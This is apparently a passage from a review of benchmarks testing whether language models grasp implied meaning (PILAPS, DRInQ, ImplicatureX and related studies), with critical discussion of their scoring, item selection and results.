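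In 2022, Hu and colleagues observed that the better models, when wrong, chose the literal answer more often than other distractors, as people did. Cao and colleagues suggest that models choose literal options because these are so close in meaning to the target line. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a literal answer whether the model missed the irony or noticed it but could not work out what the speaker meant.

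### English and Chinese

Across all three sets, the eight models averaged 66.8% in English and 63.5% in Chinese. Cao and colleagues also grouped the models by where they were developed. The four Chinese models scored higher in Chinese (70.7%) than in English (67.4%), while the four models from American companies scored lower in Chinese (56.3%) than in English (66.1%).

The second result comes almost entirely from Llama, Meta's family of open models. The three Llama models lost between 11 and 15 points in Chinese, while Gemini lost only 0.6. Cao and colleagues checked that the pattern holds when they leave out any one model. But this always leaves at least two Llama models in the group, and removing all three would leave Gemini as the only American model.

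They describe the pattern as an association and do not claim that a model's origin causes it. A likely reason is the training data. Only about 8% of Llama 3's data was in languages other than English, while DeepSeek has reported using a great deal of Chinese. Gemini's scores show that an American model need not do worse in Chinese. An English-only test would have missed the difference, because the two groups score almost the same in English.

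The pattern also appears in the constructed and brief sets, where the Chinese items are adapted from the English ones. The extended set uses only one series per language, *My Own Swordsman* for Chinese and *The Big Bang Theory* for English, so a difference found only there might have come from the series themselves.

### Asking models to reason first

Cao and colleagues also tried two ways of making models reason before they answer. In both, the model first writes some reasoning about the item, then receives the item again with that reasoning and chooses an option. With chain-of-thought prompts, the model thinks through the scenario step by step, while with theory-of-mind prompts it describes what the speaker thinks, feels or intends. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to work out other people's mental states.

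On sitcom dialogue, theory-of-mind prompts raised the average from 49.6% to 52.9% in English and from 47.9% to 53.8% in Chinese. Chain-of-thought prompts lowered it slightly in English, to 48.3%, and raised it to 49.4% in Chinese. Neither made much difference on the constructed items. The extra benefit of theory-of-mind prompts on sitcom dialogue, compared with constructed items, was not statistically reliable, though it would make sense for a prompt about the speaker's intentions to help most when the text gives little information about them.

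The effects also varied by model. Across all three sets, theory-of-mind prompts raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 66.8% to 70.6% in English and from 54.3% to 60.8% in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 3.7 points in English but almost nothing in Chinese. Gemini-3.5-Flash, which had the least room to improve, lost between 1 and 2 points in each language.

Theory-of-mind prompts lowered the share of errors that were literal readings, and chain-of-thought prompts raised it. On the English constructed items, the share fell from 79% to 73% with theory-of-mind prompts and rose to 80% with chain-of-thought prompts. On sitcom dialogue, it fell by only 1 or 2 points with theory-of-mind prompts and rose by 2 to 4 with chain-of-thought prompts. A lower share doesn't always mean better understanding. On the constructed items, the remaining errors included more wrong pragmatic, associative and non-sequitur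 answers, so the models sometimes rejected the literal reading without finding the right one.

Prompt wording also affected the scores. Cao and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt. The best theory-of-mind version, which asks what the speaker thinks or wants beyond the literal meaning of the words, averaged 68.5% across all tasks and both languages, while the other two averaged 66.8%. Part of its advantage may come from telling the model that there is a hidden meaning.

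## DRInQ: the same question in different situations

For DRInQ, Arai and Ren put the same question in different situations to test whether a model interprets it differently. A test built on sitcom lines can't show this, because each line belongs to one scene. Each DRInQ item has a short question, a description of who asks it and where, and five comments the speaker might be implying.

In one published item, a timid house guest asks a host who is sitting by an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The gold answer is "Please close the window." The distractors include advice to put on a jacket, an offer to turn on the heater, and the literal reading, that the guest wants to know whether the host feels cold. Each distractor should be a sensible reading of the question in some other situation. For example, the same question would be advice to put on a jacket if the speaker were talking to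 a friend leaving the house in a T-shirt.

### From 30 questions to 819 items

Arai and Ren picked 30 everyday questions by hand and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, expand them to 300. They removed duplicates and unnatural questions, then gave each remaining question a default comment, which is what the question would convey with no situation described.

They then needed situations that would change the question's meaning, so they used 23 labels for things people do by speaking, taken from the same theory of speech acts as Searle's indirect requests. Some get the listener to act (request, prohibit), some convey information (report, predict), some commit the speaker to something (promise, offer), and some express a feeling (thank, insult). For each question, a program ranked the labels by how far their meaning was from that of the default comment, and the researchers favoured the most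 distant.

GPT-4o received a question and a label naming a purpose, and had to write three situations in which somebody would ask the question for that purpose, along with the comment implied in each. It had to make the purpose "true and obvious" without including the speaker's private hopes or interpreting the scene. If the question could never serve the purpose, GPT-4o was to return nothing. Arai and Ren dropped comments that were too close to the default. Each question kept at least five labels with three situations apiece, for a total of at least 4,500 situations.

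The table shows the results for "Have you done your homework?"

| Situation | Purpose | Implied comment |
|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | Seek information | I want to know if you've done your homework. |
| A stern father asks his daughter, who is playing a video game | Scold | Stop playing and go do your homework now! |
| A panicked student asks her classmates | Assert | I haven't finished my homework! |
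| A tutor asks a pupil who has called to cancel a session | Confirm | I doubt you've finished your homework. |
| A teaching assistant realizes that the assignment posted was the wrong one | Express regret | I didn't want you to do that homework. |

GPT-4o returned nothing for "promise" and "prohibit", since it is hard to imagine anyone promising something with this question.

An item about the father could offer his comment and the other four as answer options. A model that ignored the situation would have no reason to change its answer from one scene to the next, so it would get most of them wrong. But the options overlap. A father who tells his daughter to stop playing probably also doubts that she has finished, so "I doubt you've finished your homework" is wrong only because it isn't his main point. The right comment may also be easy to spot without understanding implicature, because GPT-4o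 wrote it together with the scene. "Stop playing" matches the video game, and a comment written for another scene is unlikely to mention a game.

Next, 62 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, checked the items. Most of them lived in the United States. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of its five annotators chose the same comment, which left 819 items.

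They then picked out 400 of these as a "hard" set, partly because the annotators had chosen a different comment from GPT-4o's. On the hard items, the annotators' choice matched GPT-4o's comment only 27% of the time, compared with 94% on the other 419. (Together, these figures give 61% for the whole set, although the paper reports 67%.) On an ordinary sample, the two matched 81% of the time. Matches were most common when the question served as an insult or a rhetorical remark, and less common for offers and requests.

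The gold answer must be the annotators' choice. In their limitations section, Arai and Ren call GPT-4o's comments the ground truth, but people could not have scored the reported 88% on the hard items if the answer key had been comments they mostly rejected.

### A described scene instead of a conversation

The context in DRInQ is a sentence or two of narration. Nobody speaks before or after the question, so the model doesn't have to follow a conversation or consider a later remark that might change the question's meaning.

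In return, the researchers can control what varies between items. Two DRInQ items can share a question and differ only in the scene, so any change in the gold answer must come from the scene. Two sitcom lines differ in wording, speaker, plot and type of joke, and any of these might explain why a model understands one and misses the other. The published DRInQ scores are averages over single items. Counting how often a model gets every scene for a question right would make better use of the design, because a model that always interprets the question the same way can't pass that test.

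As in the constructed items of PILAPS, a narrator supplies cues, such as the father's sternness, that a listener would have to pick up from a voice or a face. The description is also so short that a reader may assume the author included every detail for a reason.

### Scores on the hard set

Arai and Ren tested twelve models, giving each three sample items first. In a second run, each model had to write an explanation before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 400 hard items, where random guessing would score 20%.

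| Model | Standard prompt | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45 | 43 |
| People (average) | 88 | |

Most of the models scored within a few points of one another, and writing an explanation made little difference except for GPT-5 Mini. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier.

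The paper gives two different scores for GPT-4o on the hard set. In the introduction it is the best model, with 76%, but in the table it has 62% and trails o3. Elsewhere, Arai and Ren give GPT-4o 82% on the full set. If the full set means the 819 items, a model with 62% on the hard ones would have to get practically all of the other 419 right to reach 82%. With 76%, it would need only 88% of them, which is more believable. GPT-4o would be 26 points behind people with the lower score and 12 with the higher one. GPT-5 Nano's scores are also odd, because it has 45% on the hard set but 41% on the full set, which includes the easier items.

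### How selection affects both scores

Even the table's figures don't measure the gap between models and people in general, because the researchers chose items in a way that tends to keep the human score high and lower the models' scores.

Every item that passed the four-of-five rule has at least 80% agreement among its own annotators. If the human score came from those same annotators' answers, it could not have been below 80%, however unclear the items were. For example, if each reader has a 70% chance of choosing the most popular comment on each item, at least four of five readers will choose it on about half of the items by chance. Those five readers would average 86% on the selected items, but five new readers would still average 70%.

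Using the same data to select cases and then to measure them is called circular analysis. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also calls it "double dipping".

Arai and Ren do not say who supplied the human score, but their figures fit this explanation. If each item's human score is either 80% (four of five annotators) or 100% (all five), an average of 88% means that the annotators were unanimous on 40% of the hard items and one dissented on the other 60%. The standard deviation of those item scores would be 9.8 points, close to the 10 reported in the paper. This could be a coincidence, since individual people's scores could also plausibly have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a fresh group did supply the score, 88% is a fair measure of how well people do on these items.

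In a typical hard item, GPT-4o intended one comment and people chose another. Language models learn from similar text, so other models may well share GPT-4o's idea of what the scene implies and lose marks for it.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a stricter kind of selection, using 18 models in turn to remove the easy items from four datasets. Filtering with stronger models left harder items, and scores generally fell. But nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose, when the researchers had used a version of that same model as the filter.

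Helping to select the questions can therefore lower a model's score. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, examined benchmarks that keep only the questions few models on a panel can solve. If the same answers are used for selection and scoring, counting a model's own answers in the selection can never raise its score. On a coding benchmark with panels of eight, it lowered a member's score by about 4 points. The drop was 1.2 points when Li selected questions with one set of answers and scored the models on answers to a different prompt format. DRInQ is closer to this second case, because GPT-4o's written comments helped determine which items counted as hard, and its later choices among the options were scored. A penalty is not certain in such cases, and its size on DRInQ is unknown.

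GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the scenes. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts for a translation test, then had each model translate all of them. An independent program judged the translations, and each model did slightly better on its own texts, by 0.09 to 0.24 places in a ranking of three. The effect was strongest in languages the models wrote poorly, so it may be small in English. Even if it is, a gap of a few points between GPT-4o and Claude on DRInQ is weak evidence of which one understands implicature better.

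A set selected with one model's help also may not stay hard. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice items until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20% right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, got 52%. Newer models might do much better on DRInQ's hard set than those in the table.

The hard set shows that models and people sometimes differ over what a scene implies. It also shows that GPT-4o doesn't always choose the comment it originally intended. If it had always done so, it would have scored 27%. To score 62%, it must have chosen the annotators' answer over its own on at least 35% of the items. A fairer estimate of the gap between models and people would need new annotators and a random sample of the situations.

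### Reading too much into a scene

Arai and Ren describe two typical mistakes. The first is assuming ill will. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People chose "I will help you, don't worry" as the implied meaning, while the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

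The second error is to give too much weight to one detail of the situation. In one example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks sheepishly, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to lower the volume, but the model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

The annotators' reading is more natural, since someone who asks for less volume usually wants it. But GPT-4o probably wrote this scene for the label "apologize", which would explain why the parent is sheepish and has something to be sorry for. If so, the model worked out the intended meaning and the annotators didn't. Arai and Ren acknowledge that some of the comments GPT-4o intended are compatible with the scene but need assumptions that people don't usually make. A sheepish look may mean nothing in particular in a real conversation, but readers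 of a one-sentence description have some reason to think it matters if they expect the details to be relevant.

These mistakes are the opposite of those in PILAPS, where models most often chose the literal option. The hard set favours items on which people rejected GPT-4o's comment, often because it went too far, so these items are most likely to reveal over-reading. The difference therefore doesn't show that models have begun to read too much into things. Arai and Ren give no counts for the two types, or for literal mistakes.

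The gold answer to the volume item is what the question asks for, which is presumably the default comment. On 73% of the hard items, people preferred something other than GPT-4o's intended comment. If they usually chose the default instead, a baseline that always chose the default, ignoring the scene, could score as much as 73%, more than any model in the table. Its actual score is probably lower, because people sometimes chose a comment written for another scene. The paper doesn't report this baseline, or how well a model does with the scene hidden.

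### Prompts against the two mistakes

Arai and Ren wrote a prompt to counter each mistake. The "charitable" prompt instructs the model not to assume malice that the context doesn't support. The "conservative" prompt instructs it not to draw an implication from a detail unless it is clearly relevant to why the question was asked. A third prompt has the model decide what the question means without the context, consider whether the context changes that meaning, and then choose. A fourth combines all three.

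DRInQ tested these prompts on six GPT models. On the full set, GPT-5 Nano rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini from 71% to 81%, close to GPT-4o's 82%. The prompt with steps helped most. Larger models gained little or nothing, much as Gemini gained nothing from extra reasoning in PILAPS.

The 32-point rise may not all come from better understanding. The researchers designed the charitable and conservative prompts after seeing the models' mistakes, and those prompts indicate which kind of answer the annotators tended to prefer. Testing the prompts on new items would show whether the advice holds more widely. Nano's starting score is also suspiciously low, given that it did better on the hard items alone. The basic prompt required a strict computer-readable format, and a small model may have lost marks for formatting errors. Arai and Ren don't report how many answers were unusable.

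### Scenes by people and by GPT-4o

In a separate study, Arai and Ren had 16 people write situations and implied comments for 64 combinations of question and purpose. Three people wrote for each combination, which produced 192 scenes. Each scene took about two minutes to write on average. Other participants then rated these scenes and GPT-4o's.

The human and GPT-4o scenes scored about the same on whether the scene made sense, whether it changed the meaning of the question, and whether it suited the purpose. The human scenes scored higher on whether a reader would infer the specific comment the writer intended. GPT-4o's scenes seemed more original in 37% of comparisons and the human ones in 22%, with no clear preference in the rest.

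One task was to write a situation in which "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" is an insult. In a human writer's version, a husband asks his wife this after a home-cooked meal has gone wrong, implying that the cooking was poor. In GPT-4o's version, an adult child asks a parent "mockingly" after seeing a messy dining area, implying that the parent can't manage the house. The word "mockingly" makes the insult almost explicit, but a messy dining area is a strange reason to ask about dinner. The husband's question is easier to imagine, though he might be trying to console her, since his tone isn't described.

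GPT-4o had an advantage in this comparison because the combinations came from items that had already passed the four-of-five check. This makes the human writers' lead on conveying the intended comment more impressive.

Arai and Ren conclude that models can write plausible scenes but often miss the implied meaning when reading them. The hard set is poor evidence for this, because people usually missed GPT-4o's intended meaning there too. On the other 419 items, people nearly always recovered the intended meaning, and the published totals imply that GPT-4o chose the right comment at least 88% of the time.

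## ImplicatureX: can models follow a meaning that is taken back?

A listener who has understood an implicature should also be able to drop it. When the passer-by adds that the garage is closed at this time of day, the driver has to stop expecting to get petrol there. DRInQ can't test this because nobody speaks after the question.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicatureX, a dataset of 271 items. Each item has an utterance that implies something, a sentence stating the implied meaning, and a later remark that cancels it. In the paper's opening example, Bo offers to help, and Aya answers, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This implies that Bo could help by buying them. Aya then adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now", and Bo no longer has a reason to go to the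 shop.

### Four kinds of item

The table gives an example of each kind, with some of the wording shortened.

| Kind and source | Items | Utterance | Implied meaning | Cancelling remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, from telephone calls | 46 | Some places nail them for tax | Not all places do | I think they all do that now |
| Discourse, from the *Wall Street Journal* | 31 | New strains of Fuji apple age as well as Granny apples | Fuji apples last as long as Granny apples | Flaws in the experiments now cast doubt on this |
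| Constructed exchanges, from earlier datasets | 144 | Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks | Bo can help by buying them | They must have done it by now |
| Natural conversation, from telephone calls | 50 | We're close to the golf course | They play golf near their home | Unfortunately the house is taking up time |

The telephone calls come from Switchboard, a collection of conversations recorded in the early 1990s, in which volunteers talked to strangers about a suggested topic. They spoke spontaneously, although the calls were arranged for the collection. The constructed exchanges reuse items from George and Mamidi, Circa, PragMega and a study of how autistic adults understand implied meaning.

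The 50 natural items matter most because the cancelling remark in each was made by one of the two people in a real telephone conversation. The researchers wrote the cancelling remarks for the scalar items and the constructed exchanges, and apparently for the newspaper excerpts too. A remark written to cancel an implied meaning usually does so clearly, but the remark about the house only makes it less likely that the speakers play much golf. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues count this as a cancellation because their definition includes remarks that weaken an implied meaning without denying it.

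The discourse items are doubtful tests of implicature. For example, if new strains of Fuji age as well as Granny apples, concluding that Fuji apples last as long takes very little inference.

ImplicatureX also leaves out cases where the context prevents an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she says some do. She implies that she doesn't know about the rest, not that some athletes don't smoke.

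### What the experts agreed on

Two linguists checked whether each implicature was plausible and whether the later remark cancelled it. Both checked the same batch of 53 items so that the researchers could compare their answers.

The two linguists agreed on the plausibility of 85% of the implicatures, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34. Both accepted 43 implicatures, both rejected 3, and they disagreed about 8. These figures add up to 54, one more than the batch. Each accepted 87% of the implicatures, so they would have agreed on 77% by chance. The results for the cancellations were similar, with 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.32.

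Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of bad items. They also report a version of kappa that assumes both labels are equally common, which is 0.70 for the implicatures. With two labels, this version equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information beyond the raw agreement.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. The researchers had planted seven faulty items in the batch to check that the linguists were paying attention. The linguists agreed on what was wrong with only five items, three with an implausible implicature and two with a failed cancellation. So for at least two of the planted faults, which were supposed to be obvious, one or both linguists must have missed the problem or identified a different one.

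One of the linguists then checked the other five batches alone, so most of the dataset has had only one expert check. This second round led to 18 new implicatures and 27 new cancellations, and the researchers dropped seven items that nobody could repair.

### Ratings from 90 readers

The researchers also recruited 90 native English speakers with a university degree through Prolific. Each reader rated how likely the implied meaning was, on a scale from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 7 ("absolutely certain"). Half of each reader's items included the cancelling remark, and nobody saw the same implicature twice. Five people rated each version of an item.

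Some people give high ratings more readily than others, so the researchers standardized the ratings. They subtracted each person's average from that person's ratings, then divided by how much those ratings varied. A score of zero means the person found the statement as likely as their average item.

The cancelling remarks worked, turning average scores from mostly positive to mostly negative. The effect was less complete in natural conversation, where the implied meanings that people found most likely before the remark also tended to be the most likely after it (a correlation of 0.63). The other three kinds of item had no such reliable correlation.

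### Three measures

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested the models by comparing probabilities. Let *b* be the implied meaning, ¬*b* its negation, *c* the context, *u* the utterance that implies *b*, and *u*ˣ the cancelling remark.

- Recognition: P(*b* | *c*, *u*) > P(¬*b* | *c*, *u*). After the utterance, the model finds the implied meaning more likely than not.
- Cancellation: P(*b* | *c*, *u*, *u*ˣ) < P(*b* | *c*, *u*). The cancelling remark lowers the probability of the implied meaning.
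- Belief update: both conditions hold for the same item.

To get these probabilities, the researchers showed a model the text and the implied meaning and asked whether this interpretation was true or false, presenting the two options in both orders. For open models, they took the probability of each answer. For the GPT models, they collected ten answers and counted how many were "true".

The next table applies the measures to Aya's remark about the drinks, using invented probabilities for four imaginary models.

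| Model | P(Bo can help) before the cancelling remark | After | Recognition | Cancellation | Belief update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | pass | pass | pass |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | pass | pass | pass |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | fail | pass | fail |
| D | 0.80 | 0.85 | pass | fail | fail |

Model B passes every measure, but relying on it would still lead Bo to buy drinks. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues describe their measures as necessary for understanding but perhaps not sufficient. A stricter measure would also require the probability of the implied meaning to fall below one half, but that would be too strict for remarks that only weaken the meaning.

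### The scores

The paper's main comparison uses the largest and newest model of each family. On constructed exchanges, people recognized 91% of the implied meanings, and the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, recognized 81% ("Thinking" means that the model reasoned before it answered). On natural conversation, people recognized 78%, and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognized 60%. For belief update, people scored 90% on constructed exchanges and 72% on natural ones, while Qwen 3 32B Thinking scored 76% and 40%.

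Scalar and discourse items were easier. With thinking mode off, Qwen 3 32B scored 93% on belief update for scalar items and 87% for discourse items, compared with 100% and 90% for people.

The full results include smaller and older models, some of which did better. The table gives percentages, and its last three rows show models from outside the main comparison.

| | Constructed: recognition | Constructed: cancellation | Constructed: update | Natural: recognition | Natural: cancellation | Natural: update |
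|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 97 | 90 | 78 | 92 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81 | 82 | 76 | 44 | 36 | 34 |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 77 | 95 | 76 | 42 | 84 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 81 | 66 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 | 94 | 79 | 56 | 82 | 46 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 59 | 88 | 54 | 78 | 66 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71 | 83 | 59 | 70 | 72 | 54 |

The best belief update score on natural conversation is therefore 54%, not 40%, and it comes from one of the smallest models. Qwen 3 4B, also a small model, recognizes natural implicatures as well as people do, while the 32-billion-parameter version scores only 48%. Each natural item is worth 2 percentage points, so some of this variation is noise, but a 30-point difference is hard to attribute to noise alone.

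A likelier explanation is that models differ in how readily they answer "true". Every item in the recognition test has "true" as its right answer, so a program that always answered "true" would score 100%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, scored 0% on all four kinds of item, as it would if it always chose "false".

GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 44% on natural conversation is only the share of items on which it preferred "true". Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues describe most of the large models as worse than random on this task because they scored below 50%. GPT-5.4 Thinking's score may instead reflect a strict standard for "true", since living near a golf course does not make it true that somebody plays golf.

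Belief update is harder to pass by luck, since the probability also has to fall. But a model that always leaned towards "true", and whose probability rose or fell at random when the text got longer, would still score about 50%. On natural conversation, only Gemma 3 4B did better than that. On constructed exchanges, the best models scored far above 50%, so their scores there are better evidence that they followed the cancellation.

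### People and models had different pass marks

A model counts as recognizing an implicature if it gives "true" a higher probability than "false". People count as recognizing it if their average standardized rating is above zero, which means only that they found the statement more likely than a typical item.

A cautious reader might rate every implied meaning 4, the middle of the scale, and every cancelled one 2. The reader's average is about 3, so each 4 becomes a positive score and counts as recognition, even though the reader never rated an implied meaning as more likely than not. A model that followed the same pattern, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, would fail every recognition item and therefore every belief update. This happens because the scoring corrects for a person's general caution by standardizing the ratings but makes no similar correction for models.

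The researchers could standardize each model's probabilities in the same way, which would also stop a model from raising its score by always answering "true". They don't report this comparison, so part of the gap in recognition and belief update may come from the scoring. The cancellation measure is less affected, since it depends only on whether the rating or probability falls.

Another difference is that people rated how likely a statement was, while models judged whether it was true. People also practiced on six examples first, and had to try again if they rated an implied meaning as unlikely or a cancelled one as likely. This taught them when the researchers expected a high or low rating. The models' prompt had no examples.

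### Answering without the conversation

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then removed both the context and the utterance, and asked the models to judge from what they already knew whether the implied meaning was true. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted every scalar implicature. They could accept that some places "nail them for tax" and others don't without reading the utterance, because general knowledge about taxes makes it likely. Their near-perfect scores on the original scalar items are therefore weak evidence that they can infer "not all" from "some".

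The table shows the percentage of implied meanings that each model accepted with and without the text.

| Model | Constructed, with text | Constructed, without | Natural, with text | Natural, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 67 | 95 | 46 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 88 | 60 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69 | 83 | 44 | 46 |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 77 | 76 | 42 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 50 | 44 | 26 |
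| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81 | 44 | 44 | 20 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best result on natural conversation in the main comparison, at 60%, but it did slightly better without the text, so its score is no evidence that it understood the speakers. The GPT-5.4 models had lower final scores on natural conversation than Llama, but they accepted far more of the implied meanings after reading the text, which suggests that they were using it.

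The researchers attribute these results to prior beliefs. That makes sense for statements about taxes, but nobody can know from general knowledge whether two unnamed people play golf near their home. When Gemma 3 27B accepts 95% of such statements from the constructed exchanges, it may just tend to answer "true". Also asking about the opposite statement would distinguish the two explanations, since a model with a real belief would reject one of the two. The paper doesn't report this test, or any human ratings made without the text.

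A prior belief can also help with belief update. Suppose a model already assigns a high probability to the statement that not all places charge the tax. The remark "I think they all do that now" contradicts that statement, so the model lowers the probability and passes without having inferred anything from "some". The natural items are less open to this shortcut, because a remark about a house taking up time doesn't directly contradict a statement about golf.

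### Saying outright that the implied meaning is off

In another control, the researchers replaced each cancelling remark with an explicit one, such as "Though, I don't mean to imply that I can't help you with this problem." This made the cancellation easier to follow in most cases. On natural conversation, Qwen 2.5 72B's score rose from 68% to 92% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 60% to 84%. The gains were smaller for Qwen 3 32B Thinking, from 84% to 88%, and GPT-5.4, from 38% to 50%.

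Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues treat 100% as the highest possible score and suggest that models may have trouble with negation. But a speaker who says "I don't mean to imply that" declines to commit herself to the implied claim without denying it. If Aya said she didn't mean Bo could help with the drinks, Cai might still need some, and Bo could reasonably leave his estimate unchanged.

Another doubt is that a denial can leave the hint in place, as in Weiner's case of the train passenger. Colonna Dahlman (2013), in *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable*, argues that such cases don't refute Grice. Even so, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues report no human ratings for the explicit versions, so it is unclear whether every denial removes the hint.

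A simpler explanation for the GPT scores is the way items are scored. If GPT-5.4 answers "true" zero times out of ten before the denial, the count cannot fall, so the item is scored as a failure even if the model understands the denial. Both versions of GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of the natural implicatures before the denial, and both reached exactly 50% with explicit denials. The open models are scored on exact probabilities, which can show a much smaller fall.

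### Strengthening and irrelevant remarks

The researchers also tried remarks that supported the implied meaning or had nothing to do with it. In the exchange about helping, a supporting remark is "Maybe go over and ask them?" The irrelevant remarks were cancelling remarks from other items, such as one about submitting some work before a laptop broke.

On natural conversation, GPT-5.4 kept its belief after an irrelevant remark in 96% of cases. When the remark strengthened or cancelled the implied meaning, it updated its belief correctly in only 32% of cases for each. The full results list the same figures for the Thinking version, except that its score for cancelling is 34%. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them.

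The comparison is unfair to the models, because the test for keeping a belief is much easier to pass. A model passes if it gives the same verdict, true or false, before and after the irrelevant remark, even if it never recognized the implicature. Qwen 3 0.6B, which apparently answers "false" to everything, scores 100%.

For a strengthening remark, by contrast, the probability has to rise, so a GPT model that already answers "true" ten times out of ten cannot pass. On constructed exchanges, GPT-5.4 Thinking recognized 81% of the implied meanings and passed the strengthening test on 21%. This gap would be expected if the model was already certain of most of the meanings it recognized.

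A fairer control would count how often an irrelevant remark lowers the probability at all. A cancellation score of 60% would be unimpressive if irrelevant remarks did this half the time, but it would show sensitivity to what the speaker said if they almost never did.

### Models that cancel an implicature themselves

Reasoning before answering helped Qwen 3 with cancellations but often hurt its recognition of scalar implicatures. With up to 512 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter version's score rose from 67% to 98% on scalar cancellation but fell from 89% to 59% on scalar recognition.

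Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, point out that this observation rests on 46 items and a single limit on reasoning, with no margins of error. They studied the effect directly by changing only how much a given model reasoned. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model decides whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. They avoided "true or false" as their main question because the literal answer to it is technically correct.

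On 300 items for each word, Qwen3-8B interpreted "some" as "not all" 38 percentage points less often with full reasoning, and "or" as "not both" less often by the same amount. Reasoning also made 30 of 40 open models, as well as GPT-5, more literal about at least one of the two words. Some models became less literal, including DeepSeek-V4, which more often took "some" to mean "not all" when it reasoned.

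Kou and colleagues also cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at various points and made it answer. It chose "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% when it finished reasoning. The model often chose the implied meaning early on and then rejected it, although the speaker had taken nothing back. The same tendency to check what strictly follows would help it detect that "they all do that now" contradicts "not all".

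Reasoning can make models worse at interpreting what "some" implies but better at interpreting indirect answers such as "I have to work". It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Circa's indirect answers by 17.5 points.

### When experience with a speaker cancels the inference

In ImplicatureX, different readers rated the versions of an item with and without a cancelling remark, and each model received the two versions as separate prompts, so neither readers nor models revised an earlier interpretation. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn during a session that a particular speaker's implied meanings are unreliable.

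The model follows a speaker's instructions to build structures from coloured blocks. The speaker might ask for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside them, without naming a colour. A listener would naturally infer that these should be blue too. This kind of inference is always right for a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but for Literal Lisa it is right for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model receives feedback on what the speaker wanted.

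When rating their confidence from 1 to 4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less confident in Lisa's incomplete instructions than in Pia's, by 0.6 and 0.28 points. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings differed by only 0.1. All three models gave high confidence ratings to complete instructions from either speaker, so they weren't treating Lisa as unreliable in general.

In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question deducted 5. A model that asks and then builds correctly therefore earns 5 points, while guessing with a probability *p* of being right earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, so asking is better when *p* is below 0.75. A builder who knew both speakers would ask about every incomplete instruction from Lisa, where guessing loses 3.3 points on average, but would never question Pia.

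| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had shown the largest difference in confidence, but it asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it. Each approach worked with one speaker but lost points with the other.

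People adjusted more, though under different rules. They could type questions but got no answers and were not penalized for asking. Half of the sample, 40 participants, asked at least one question. This group asked questions on 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's.

When asked afterwards to compare the speakers, all three models correctly identified Pia as easier to follow. They attributed this to Lisa leaving out information more often, but both speakers had left it out equally often.

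## Tests in which the model must reply: PragmatiCQA and generated responses

In the block-building experiment, GPT-5.1 was less confident about Literal Lisa's incomplete instructions but never asked her a question. A model can likewise interpret a remark correctly and still respond badly. Most of the tests so far measure only the model's interpretation, but chatbot users see its replies.

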